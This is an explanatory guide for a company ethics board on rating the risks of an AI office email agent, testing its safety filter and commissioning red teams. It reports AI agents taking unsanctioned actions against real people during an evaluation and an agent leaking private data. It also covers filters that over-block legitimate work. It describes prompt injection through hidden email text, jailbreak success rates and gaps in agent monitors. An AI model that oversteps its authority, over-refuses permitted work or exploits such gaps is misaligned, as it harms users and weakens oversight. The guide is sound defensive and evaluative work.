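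This is a small test, and the severity figures were the researchers' own judgements, rounded to powers of ten. It suggests that the worst case is possible but not typical. The researchers advise against abandoning matrices entirely. They recommend checking for a negative correlation and using a matrix to inform a decision, not to determine it. They do not offer an alternative for hazards that lack data.

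In *What's right with risk matrices?* (2017), risk consultant Julian Talbot answers Cox more directly. He accepts all of Cox's points but argues that most of the flaws matter only when a company uses a matrix by itself. No method can rank every pair of hazards correctly. A risk among the top ten needs attention, and whether it ranks third or fourth hardly matters. The discussion that leads to a rating can also be more useful than the rating.

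Talbot gives the example of a leaking pipe in an office kitchen. The assessors first thought it unlikely that someone would slip and get hurt, but the incident records showed that this had happened more than seven times in ten years. The risk was still rated low. It made sense to call a plumber anyway because the repair was cheap, but a risk matrix doesn't include the cost of removing a risk.

Talbot is wrong that adding and multiplying band numbers give the same order in practice, since hazards B and C tie under one method but not the other. Both sides also have something to promote. Talbot helped build software for creating matrices, and Krisper, who wants companies to replace matrices with full calculations, belongs to a group developing a tool for such calculations.

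Nobody in this debate has refuted Cox's mathematics. Defenders of risk matrices mostly recommend using them more narrowly. *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, similarly describes a matrix as a screening tool. An ethics board can reasonably use a heatmap to choose which hazards to discuss first. It should not infer from the colours that one yellow hazard is worse than another, or treat a green cell as proof that a hazard is harmless. The simplest protection is to ask the assessment team for any numbers behind each rating.

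Good labels for the bands also help, especially if the directors will see the heatmap. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,699 people in total, using made-up flood risks. A matrix was not always easier to understand than a short text. People did better when the labels grew at the same rate as the risk, for instance 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 when each band is five times as likely as the last. Many matrices number such bands from 1 to 5, which makes the steps look equal. For the office agent, labels of 1, 10 and 100 would be clearer than 1, 2 and 3.

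### What a useful comment contains

A good comment contains enough detail for the assessment team to check it and perhaps prove it wrong. "This seems too low" is not much use, because the team can only reply that it disagrees.

Before debating a rating, the ethics board should check that everyone is rating the same event. Talbot recommends that a risk description name the source, the event, the thing at risk and the consequence. "Loss of confidential information" could refer to espionage, a stolen briefcase or an employee attaching the wrong file, and each has a different likelihood.

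Suppose the team has rated hidden instructions 1 for likelihood and 2 for severity, which makes the hazard green. The ethics board could work through five points.

1. **The evidence behind the rating.** The team sent the agent 200 emails with hidden instructions, and none of them worked. Members should ask who wrote the emails and how much they varied. If one engineer wrote all 200 with the same trick, the team has learned a lot about that trick and little about others.
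2. **A range instead of a point.** No successes in 200 attempts does not mean that the success rate is zero. By the usual statistical standard (95% confidence), it could be as high as 1.5%. If the true rate is 1% and strangers send 50 such emails in the first year, the chance that at least one works is about 40%.
3. **Who bears the harm.** The severity scale counts people and ignores who they are. Most of those affected would be clients whose contracts were in the mailbox. They did not choose the agent and gain nothing from it, which many people would consider worse than the same harm to a user who accepted the risk.
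4. **Whether the rating already assumes safeguards.** If the safety filter was on during the tests, the rating describes the agent with a working filter. Talbot's charts show a risk both with and without its controls. A large gap between the two means that a great deal depends on the filter.
5. **What would change the rating.** The ethics board should name a result that would make it raise or lower its estimate. This gives the team something to do, and it makes it harder for either side to defend its first opinion whatever happens.

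The comment itself can be short:

> We would rate the likelihood 3, not 1. Your tests are compatible with a success rate of 1% per email, and at that rate 50 attempts in a year would have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. We put the chance of a successful attack during the year at 5% to 60%. The range is wide mainly because we do not know how many people will try. All 200 test emails hid their instructions in white text on a white background, so please test other ways of hiding them. Please also rate the hazard with the safety filter off. The people harmed would mostly be users' clients, who have not agreed to the risk. We would lower our rating to 2 if the agent needed the user's approval to send a file to a new address.

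If the team agrees, the score rises from 2 to 6, and the hazard goes from green to red. The likelihood scale covers all customers for a whole year, but the team apparently rated the likelihood for a single email. Such mistakes are easy to make, and spotting them does not require technical knowledge.

Members should also be suspicious if most ratings are in the middle. Krisper notes that people tend to avoid the ends of a scale. The team can reduce this tendency by writing down a percentage and a number of people before looking up the corresponding bands.

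The ethics board does not have time to write such comments on all 17 hazards. Good candidates for comment are hazards near the edge of a band, those with very severe consequences but a low likelihood, and those whose rating is based on a single test.

### Collecting members' estimates with the Delphi technique

The board needs a way to arrive at the range of 5% to 60% in the comment. If the members just discuss the question, the first or most senior person to speak may influence everyone else. The Delphi technique, which began as a military forecasting method, avoids this. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend it for estimating the likelihood of key risks.

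1. A coordinator writes precise questions, such as "What is the chance that hidden instructions cause a leak in the first year?"
2. Each participant answers alone and gives reasons.
3. The coordinator shares all the answers and reasons without names.
4. Participants reconsider and answer again. The process stops when they agree or when the answers no longer change, usually after two to four rounds.

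Suppose an ethics board with seven members starts with likelihood estimates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 40%. The member who wrote 40% explains that an attacker can buy the agent and practise on it until an email works. The member who wrote 1% had assumed that attackers would get only one try. In the second round, the estimates are 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 35% and 40%. The median has risen from 5% to 20%, which moves the hazard up a band. The board should report the spread along with the median, so that the team knows how much its reviewers still disagree.

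For near-term forecasts and quantities that researchers can check, the technique is usually more accurate than an average of separate guesses or an ordinary group discussion. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of its long-term accuracy, a 30-year forecast about mental health professions in the United States, in which participants correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 scenarios would happen. That result is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how accurate the technique would be for new technology, and unprecedented events are especially hard to forecast.

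*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) shows one way to collect experts' risk estimates. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited, nine took part. They answered in two rounds, with a moderated online discussion in between. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values.

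The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some experts whose estimates were furthest from the group's gave wide ranges, as one might hope, but other outliers seemed confident. One expert estimated a risk with AI at a third of the figure supplied for the risk without AI, possibly because the expert had overlooked that figure. Murray and colleagues also caution that all the experts could be far from the truth, so agreement in the last round doesn't guarantee accuracy.

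Members of an ethics board can see confidential test results, which outside experts on such a panel often cannot, and they are easier to reach. But seven colleagues can probably guess who wrote what, so the coordinator should paraphrase the reasons and should not be anyone's manager. Each expert in the cybersecurity study was asked for about 50 estimates, and the whole process can take weeks or months. With six weeks until release, the ethics board should limit itself to perhaps three questions and two rounds.

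### Capability tiers at AI companies

To rate severe risks, companies that develop the most advanced models usually define levels of dangerous ability in advance instead, test whether a model has reached one, and attach safeguards to each level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels. "High" means that a model could significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" means that it could open up an unprecedented new one. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

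| Tier for cyberattacks | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful weaknesses | Security controls and safeguards before outside release, and before large-scale use inside the company |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Stop further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |

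OpenAI used the upper tier in August 2026, when its Astra model did so well in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out Critical ability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tightened its security, began to monitor everything Astra did as an agent, and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. The rating had consequences while the model was still in development. With a heatmap, by contrast, a team that dislikes the consequences of a red cell can argue for a lower likelihood rating.

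Tiers have weaknesses too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises them for using ability as a stand-in for risk, which often leaves out circumstances such as who is likely to attack. Murray and colleagues add that a company that never measures risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough.

Many companies also consider only the risk that a model adds to some baseline, and they choose different baselines. OpenAI's High tier for biological weapons, for example, concerns help beyond what a person could get from the tools available in 2021. With a later baseline, the same model might appear to add much less risk.

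Risk tiers at different companies are hard to compare. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, note that OpenAI's cyber tiers depend on what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much expected harm the model adds. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High tier without meeting Google DeepMind's threshold.

An ethics board can question a tier in much the same way as it would question a cell in a heatmap. It can start by asking how many times the company ran the test. In 2026, one model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues point out that this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. The board can also ask how much computing the model could use, since models got further through this attack when they could use more. A model that fails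 every time with little computing might succeed with more.

Tiers are of little help for the office agent. Even a bad leak of contracts would be far less severe than thousands of deaths, so the agent could be below every tier and still harm hundreds of people. The company should ask its supplier which tier the underlying model has reached, and keep using its own heatmap for all other risks.

### Quantitative risk models

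A third approach estimates the harm itself. Murray and colleagues built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The researchers estimated each factor first for attackers without AI and then for attackers with it. A computer drew thousands of random values from ranges given by experts and combined them to produce a spread of possible totals instead of one figure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the method, which is meant to work for all four of the severe risks in the EU code of practice.

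In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage. However, human experts provided estimates for only one model. For the others, the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts, and one human expert reviewed its answers. Where human and simulated experts estimated the same attack, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They published the numbers so that experts can see exactly where they disagree.

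Anterola and colleagues applied similar calculations to the companies' thresholds and found that the added harm depends heavily on the conditions of a release. They considered a model that can carry out a complete network attack by itself. To keep the added harm below a billion dollars a year, restrictions would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. The researchers chose many of the inputs themselves and call the result illustrative. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

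The EU code requires "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no consensus on what that is, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts. Nuclear engineers have calculated the probability of major accidents since the 1970s, but they can list in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail. A general-purpose AI system can fail in far more ways. One adaptation for AI that Jackson and colleagues recommend gives risk levels in bands, with a written record of the assumptions behind each. In practice, the result is fairly similar to a heatmap with good comments.

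An ethics board can try a small version with a spreadsheet. For hidden instructions, it needs three numbers:

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails in the first year | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Chance that one of them works | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| People harmed each time | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| **Expected number of people harmed** | **0.05** | **7.5** | **750** |

The outer columns exaggerate the uncertainty, because the three factors are unlikely to be all at their lowest or all at their highest. Even so, no single cell on the heatmap could represent this range accurately.

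The estimate for the number of malicious emails is the most uncertain. Its range spans a factor of 100, compared with 15 for the success rate and 10 for the number of people harmed. More tests of the agent would narrow only the range for the success rate. To better estimate the number of malicious emails, the company would have to ask its security staff or other companies with similar products, or release the agent to a few customers first and count the malicious emails it receives.

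## Testing a safety filter

In its comment on hidden instructions, the ethics board asked the assessment team to rate the hazard with the safety filter off. A rating that depends on the filter is only as reliable as the filter, so the members now need to know how well it works. Schuett and colleagues suggested that an ethics board could try to bypass the filter. That test is useful, but part-time members are better at two simpler checks: which harms the filter covers and how often it makes mistakes on ordinary requests.

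### What a filter does and how it goes wrong

A safety filter usually consists of classifiers, small AI systems that read a user's request, the model's answer or both, and decide whether to block them. They work alongside the main model, which is itself trained to refuse harmful requests. When a classifier finds something harmful, the product may refuse to answer, pass the request to a weaker model, or pause until the user has checked the product's actions.

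Some filters work in two stages to save computing power. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model reads the conversation and decides whether to block the answer. The fast stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because a false alarm only sends the conversation to the slower model.

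A filter can let a harmful request through, or it can block a legitimate one. An ethics board needs the rates of both errors, as these invented counts for three filters show:

| Filter | Harmful requests let through, out of 1,000 | Legitimate requests blocked, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 (5%) | 100 (0.1%) |
| B | 10 (1%) | 5,000 (5%) |
| C | 0 (0%) | 100,000 (100%) |

C does best in the middle column, but only because it blocks everything. The choice between A and B is harder. In this test, B stops 40 more harmful requests than A but also blocks 4,900 more legitimate ones, or about 120 for each extra harmful request it stops. That might be acceptable for preventing help with a biological weapon, but not for preventing rude emails. An ethics board can judge this as well as the assessment team can.

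Harmful requests are usually rarer than they are in the table. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, about half of the requests that A blocks are legitimate, as are 98% of those that B blocks.

A refusal rate can be misleading on its own. When OpenAI tested its models with requests for help with cyberattacks, its cheapest GPT-6 model, Luna, refused 87.5% of them, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. But OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may only reflect a tendency to refuse more requests of all kinds, including legitimate ones.

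Over-blocking can also be deliberate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with unusually strict filters. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. An ethics board should ask how wide the margin is and who chose it.

### Does the filter cover the right harms?

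Board members can check for themselves which hazards the filter covers, without any statistics. They go through the 17 hazards in the office agent's register and ask the assessment team which ones the filter should stop. Then they send the filter a few obvious examples of each. If ten plain requests for a scam email all get through, the filter probably does not cover scams.

Such gaps do occur. In 2022, researchers found that one image generator's undocumented filter screened for only one kind of harm.

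Companies now sometimes publish what a filter is meant to block. In July 2026, Anthropic listed what Fable 5's cybersecurity filter should and should not block. For example, it should block ransomware, but fraud and scams without malware are outside its scope. Separate filters cover some of the excluded topics. If the office agent ran on a model like this, the assessment team would need to ask the supplier which filter, if any, covers entry 11, in which a user has the agent send scam emails, rather than assume that the "cyber" filter does.

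A filter designed to detect malicious users will also do little to prevent the agent's own mistakes, such as sending a confidential attachment to an outsider. OpenAI ran deliberately difficult tests of Astra in simulated workplace software, including email. Astra disclosed data it should have kept private at a rate of 4.5%, even with instructions about when to ask the user for approval.

OpenAI has a separate monitor for agents that go beyond what the user asked for. It can pause a conversation when it detects a serious problem, but OpenAI does not apply it to one of its interfaces for developers. For some requests through another interface, the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause the agent automatically. Two products that use the same model can therefore have different protection, so the ethics board should ask which interface the office agent uses.

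### How often does it fail on ordinary harmful requests?

Suppose the assessment team draws 300 harmful requests at random and the filter blocks all of them. As with the 200 test emails, the failure rate could still be above zero. A filter that let through 1% of harmful requests would block all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The probability is smaller for any higher failure rate, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%.

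A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer. After *n* random tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. The rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so *p* is about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

The bound looks reassuring until someone multiplies it by the number of requests. Suppose the office agent is a success and receives a million harmful requests:

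| Random tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Harmful requests that could get through, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 100 |

The true number could be much lower, but 300 tests are too few to distinguish a filter that lets through 10,000 requests from one that lets through ten. The team would need 300,000 tests without a failure to support a limit of one failure in 100,000, like the pharmacy chain's.

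The rule applies only when there are no failures. One failure in 300 requests raises the bound to about 1.6%. If the team corrects that failure, it needs to test the filter again on new requests. It cannot report a clean result from the same 300, because it has now adjusted the filter to them.

The tests also have to be as varied as the requests users will send, unlike the 200 emails that all used white text. Nobody knows exactly what users will ask before release, so the team could use requests from a similar product or run a trial with a few customers. The tests should include languages other than English because, according to the register, the agent works less well in them.

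Ethics board members do not have time to write 3,000 harmful requests, but they can check how the team chose its sample, read 50 of the answers the team counted as safe, and work out the upper bound on the failure rate if the team reported only "no failures".

Board members can contribute more on over-blocking. The rule of three applies here too: if the filter blocks none of 300 legitimate messages, it could still be blocking up to 1% of them, or 100,000 out of ten million. Members from different departments have good test material in their mailboxes. Human resources staff receive complaints that quote insults word for word, lawyers write about fraud, and security staff forward scam emails to warn their colleagues. Each member could have the agent process a week of their mail and count how often the filter wrongly stops it.

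### How long does it hold against an expert?

The rule of three assumes that future requests will be like the tests, but someone trying to get past the filter will look for requests that are different.

People trying to get past the filter can also try again. Even a 1% chance of success adds up over repeated attempts, as the ethics board pointed out in its comment on hidden instructions, and a skilled person learns from each blocked request. Once something works, they can reuse it or share it with others, and the filter might then fail on almost all of their requests. If enough people do this, far more than 10,000 of the million harmful requests could get through.

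A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works for many different harmful requests. Testers measure how well a system resists determined people by counting the hours, attempts or money it takes them to succeed.

In OpenAI's own automated test of hidden instructions, the most urgent hazard for the office agent, Astra withstood 99.79% of single attempts. The testing company Gray Swan used a benchmark of 1,810 selected attacks and allowed 15 attempts per scenario. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of those attempts would succeed, down from 27.0% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests are not directly comparable because they used different attacks, but an ethics board that heard only about the first would probably think the problem was solved.

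Part-time board members cannot properly test a safety filter's resistance to attack. If one of them gets past the filter in an afternoon, the company has a serious problem, because experts will manage it too. If none of them does, the ethics board has learned almost nothing about whether experts could, and it should not report that it tested the filter's resistance to attack. Schuett and colleagues thought it would be particularly bad if other teams relied on an ethics board that could only do sanity checks. To get real evidence of how the filter holds up against experts, the company has to bring in specialists.

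Members can, however, test how the company reacts when somebody gets past the filter. Anthropic considers it likely impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them so slow and costly to develop that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them widely. A filter that takes an expert 40 hours to defeat is much more useful if the company notices the bypass within a day than if it notices after a month. The ethics board could report an invented bypass on a Friday evening and measure how long it takes for someone with the power to change the filter to read the message.

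It also helps to agree in advance on what counts as serious. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The score depends on how much the attacker gains over existing tools, how many tasks the jailbreak works for, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. These criteria would need little change for the office agent.

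### What companies have published

Few published results give both error rates for a system with its filter on. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives them for two generations of filters meant to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI reports both rates from an outside test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

| System | Harmful requests that got through | Legitimate requests blocked |
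|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first filter, 2025 | 4.4% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test (86% without the filter) | 0.38% in real traffic |
| Anthropic's second filter, January 2026 | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts by testers | 0.05% in a month of real traffic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.8% in SecureBio's test | 1% in SecureBio's test |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 17.1% in SecureBio's test | 4.7% in SecureBio's test |

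These figures are a poor basis for ranking the two companies, because Anthropic measured over-blocking on everything users sent, most of which has nothing to do with weapons, whereas SecureBio chose its requests to test biology safeguards.

Anthropic's first filter shows that an error can matter even when it is not statistically significant. In 2025, Anthropic reported that the filter caused no statistically significant increase in refusals in real traffic. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the second filter, says that the first filter's 0.38% refusal rate and extra computation limited its practical use. At that rate, the first filter would refuse 3,800 out of a million harmless requests, compared with 500 for the second.

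Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the second filter and found one vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic also expresses this result as 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The arithmetic is correct, but this is not the kind of failure rate the rule of three applies to. The attempts were not a random sample of what users send, and someone who knew the vulnerability could use it repeatedly.

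Fable 5's filters cover much more, and harmless requests trigger them more often. At launch, Anthropic said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, including correct blocks, but some users were affected far more than others. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had intentionally blocked almost all questions about biology, so a biologist could hardly use the model for work while most other customers noticed nothing. An update in August cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful requests, but the announcement doesn't give the share it missed. An ethics board that received such a report would know that the filter blocked far fewer harmless requests, but would have to ask how many harmful ones it let through.

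A long search that finds no jailbreak guarantees little, as Fable 5 also shows. Before the launch, an outside programme that rewarded people for finding weaknesses had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on the model because researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic judged the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. Its new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless programming work more often.

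Users can help find over-blocking only if they know when something has been blocked. Fable 5 initially had hidden restrictions on work that could help others develop advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic decided to make the restrictions visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". The office agent should likewise tell users when its filter has stopped something.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% confidence interval for Astra runs from 88.4% to 94.4%. This is OpenAI's most prominent figure for Astra, but it doesn't measure how well a filter works. According to the system card, the tests cover the model alone, without the filters that customers' requests pass through. OpenAI had other AI models write the test requests specifically to defeat earlier GPT models,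 so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly. Half of the requests came from an attacking model that played no part in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise them.

In SecureBio's test, which included the filters, Astra let through about half as many of the requests it should have refused as GPT-5.6 Sol did, but it blocked almost five times as many legitimate ones. SecureBio counted an answer without real substance as a refusal. In its earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol, it noted that the answers that got through varied a lot in how risky they were. The 17.1% figure is therefore not the share of requests that led to dangerous help.

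OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), by contrast, says that Astra avoids unnecessary refusals better than its predecessor. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI's comparison covers a wider range of sensitive topics and leaves out the filters. When OpenAI tested the model on biology, it also found slightly more unnecessary refusals than before.

OpenAI warns that Astra's extra checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. For the office agent, a block halfway through a task can be worse than a refusal at the start. If the filter stops the agent after it has booked a restaurant but before it has told the client, the client may miss the dinner. The assessment team should therefore test the filter on whole tasks as well as single messages.

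## Commissioning a red team

The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for groups that modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, and the term later spread to computer security. An ethics board can hire a red team to find out how long the office agent's safeguards would hold against experts, which the board's part-time members cannot find out themselves.

### From the question to the retest

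OpenAI has used outside red teams since 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes four steps: choose the testers, decide which version of the model they get, give them instructions and a way to record findings, and turn the results into tests. An ethics board has more to decide, because it does not own the product and has to ask the assessment team for almost everything.

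| Stage | What the ethics board decides | What it needs from the assessment team |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which hazard to test, and which result would be serious | The risk register, earlier test results and known weaknesses |
| Testers | Whom to hire, and which conflicts of interest rule someone out | Names of contractors who helped build or test the product |
| Access | Which version, and whether the safeguards are on | A working copy, test accounts and someone to answer questions |
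| Time and budget | The number of days and the fee, including a retest | The release schedule, and how long fixes usually take |
| Dangerous findings | Who hears about them, and when testing must stop | An engineer who can act at any hour |
| Report | The format, and who receives it | A written response, separate from the report |
| Retest | Whether the fixes are good enough | The new version and a list of changes |

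A red team needs a specific question. At OpenAI, each area of testing ideally starts from a hypothesis about who or what could cause a risk, and who would suffer. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) also advise starting with the possible harm and working backwards. Microsoft's red team had completed over 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. For the office agent, the harm could be that a client's contract reaches a stranger, and the red team would ask whether someone who can only send email could cause this.

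The ethics board should decide in advance which results it will treat as serious, because after a bad result, somebody will try to explain it away. For hidden instructions, it could count any leak that the testers can reproduce with the safety filter on. Such a leak is serious even if the attack rarely works. An attack that succeeds once in 50 tries would put the hazard in the highest likelihood band if strangers sent 50 such emails in the first year.

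The choice of testers affects what they find. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares six published exercises, in which the testers were hand-picked experts, crowds (paid workers or event visitors) or language models. Crowd testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to one topic because it easily produced harmful answers. Experts had more time and explored risks in more detail, but whoever picks them can also introduce bias.

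For the office agent, the ethics board needs security specialists who know both ordinary software and AI. It should also add someone who knows office work, such as a personal assistant, because a security specialist may not think of behaving like an innocent user. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when somebody deliberately provokes it.

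Every version of a product has drawbacks for testing. Testers can learn what the model is capable of from an early version that lacks safeguards, but Ahmad and colleagues note that the test findings may be out of date by the release. A nearly finished version is closer to what customers will use, although it may still lack some of the company's monitoring. Testing the released product is fully realistic, but users are already at risk by then.

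With six weeks to go, the office agent's red team should test the nearly finished version with the filter on, then spend a few days testing it with the filter off. The testers also need access to the whole product because, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the most effective attacks often combine weaknesses in several parts of a system.

Published exercises vary widely in length. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and automated methods and found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two of the six exercises in the 2024 comparison reported six to seven months of work before a release. None of the six disclosed its full cost, so an ethics board has little information for setting a budget.

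It also has to decide what to pay for. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on protecting AI companies from attack, calls for incentives that reward a thorough search instead of minimal effort. Paying per finding could backfire, because testers might collect easy ones, as the crowds did. A fixed fee that includes the retest seems safer.

### Dangerous findings and protection for testers

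If the details of a red team's successful attack leak before the company has fixed the weakness, other people can use them. The ethics board should therefore name the few people who may see the details, and require the red team to report anything serious on the day it finds it.

The test itself can also harm outsiders. In 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity evaluation. It has since changed how it secures its tests. The office agent can send email, so its testers should use fake mailboxes on a system that cannot deliver messages to real addresses.

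Testers also need protection, because they may spend days reading disturbing material. To protect them, Ahmad and colleagues recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental health support. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that testers must be able to step away when they need to.

Red teaming also carries legal risk. For their 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, received no reply, and left those models out. Careful researchers may therefore avoid the products that most need testing, while criminals attack them without permission.

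The company should give a contracted red team written permission that names the systems, accounts and dates covered, and promise not to sue anyone for honest work within those limits. The supplier of the office agent's underlying model has to agree to the testing too, or it may mistake the testers for criminals and suspend their accounts. The ethics board could ask the company to make a similar promise to outsiders who report a weakness uninvited.

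### The report and the retest

OpenAI usually asks its testers to record the conversation, the type of problem, the level of risk and why they chose that level. For the office agent, the ethics board should also ask testers how often each attack works. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a model can respond differently to the same request, so testers can't infer much from one harmful answer about how likely the next one is. When Microsoft's team checked an image generator for gender bias, it sent each request 50 times.

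The report should also list the hazards that nobody tested, as Feffer and colleagues recommended in 2024. It should include any weakness that the testers noticed but could not exploit, because someone with more time might succeed.

Some findings will not fit any existing rule. Testers of OpenAI's GPT-4o found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice by accident. Ahmad and colleagues explain that in such cases the company has to decide whether to write a new policy or change what it wants the model to do. An ethics board is well placed to advise because the decision concerns acceptable behaviour more than engineering.

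At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. They repeat this cycle until the product withstands a wide range of attacks. A fix can create new problems, so a retest should include ordinary tasks as well as the original attacks and close variants.

Companies can also turn the findings into automated tests for later versions. OpenAI did this with the voice problem, and before releasing its Astra model, it checked the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. The office agent's engineers could run such tests before every update at little cost.

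### What changes when the ethics board commissions the work

A product team can also commission a red team. It knows the product better than an ethics board does and can act on the findings faster. At OpenAI, internal teams generally make the first decisions about what to test. But a product team also wants to release on time. Nobody appears to have compared the two arrangements, so the argument for involving an ethics board rests mostly on that incentive.

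Whoever writes a red team's instructions has a lot of influence over the result. In a 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave the resulting 45 versions to an AI attacker, which made 22,500 attempts against five models. About 21.7% of attacks succeeded when the instructions included examples, compared with 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was lower when the instructions defined harm explicitly (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as changing the model (1.31).

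The testers in this study were AI models, so people might respond differently. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so other differences between those texts may explain part of the effect of the examples and definitions. The researchers varied the kind of harm themselves, which makes that result more reliable. A product team could get a better-looking report, even unintentionally, by asking about harms it has already dealt with.

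*From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026) suggests a remedy in its rules for red teams that challenge a company's strategy, which would also suit a product. The person responsible for the strategy cannot narrow the red team's scope, and the red team has no part in carrying out the strategy and no commercial interest in its continuing. For the office agent, the product team could add questions to the brief but not remove any, and the ethics board would avoid a firm that hopes for more work from that team.

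The ethics board should receive the red team's report at the same time as the product team. If the product team gets it first, it can ask for milder wording before anyone else has read the original. The product team's response should go in a separate document. Serious weaknesses are an exception, since the engineers need to hear about those immediately.

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues worried that internal red teams might never recommend blocking a release, and that outside teams might recommend it but lack the power to enforce it. An ethics board could help by taking an outside team's recommendation to people who can block the release. But the board's members are also employees, and may be reluctant to do this for the same reasons as an internal red team.

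Freedom to publish is the hardest to secure. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, companies often choose and pay their outside assessors, define the scope, and may be able to veto publishing bad results. Although an ethics board cannot change who pays, it can insist on a contract that lets the testers publish after a fixed period, such as 90 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The company's lawyers will want a say in this, so the ethics board should raise it in the first week.

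### What the UK institute found

AISI's tests of OpenAI's models show why outside testers and publication are worthwhile. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

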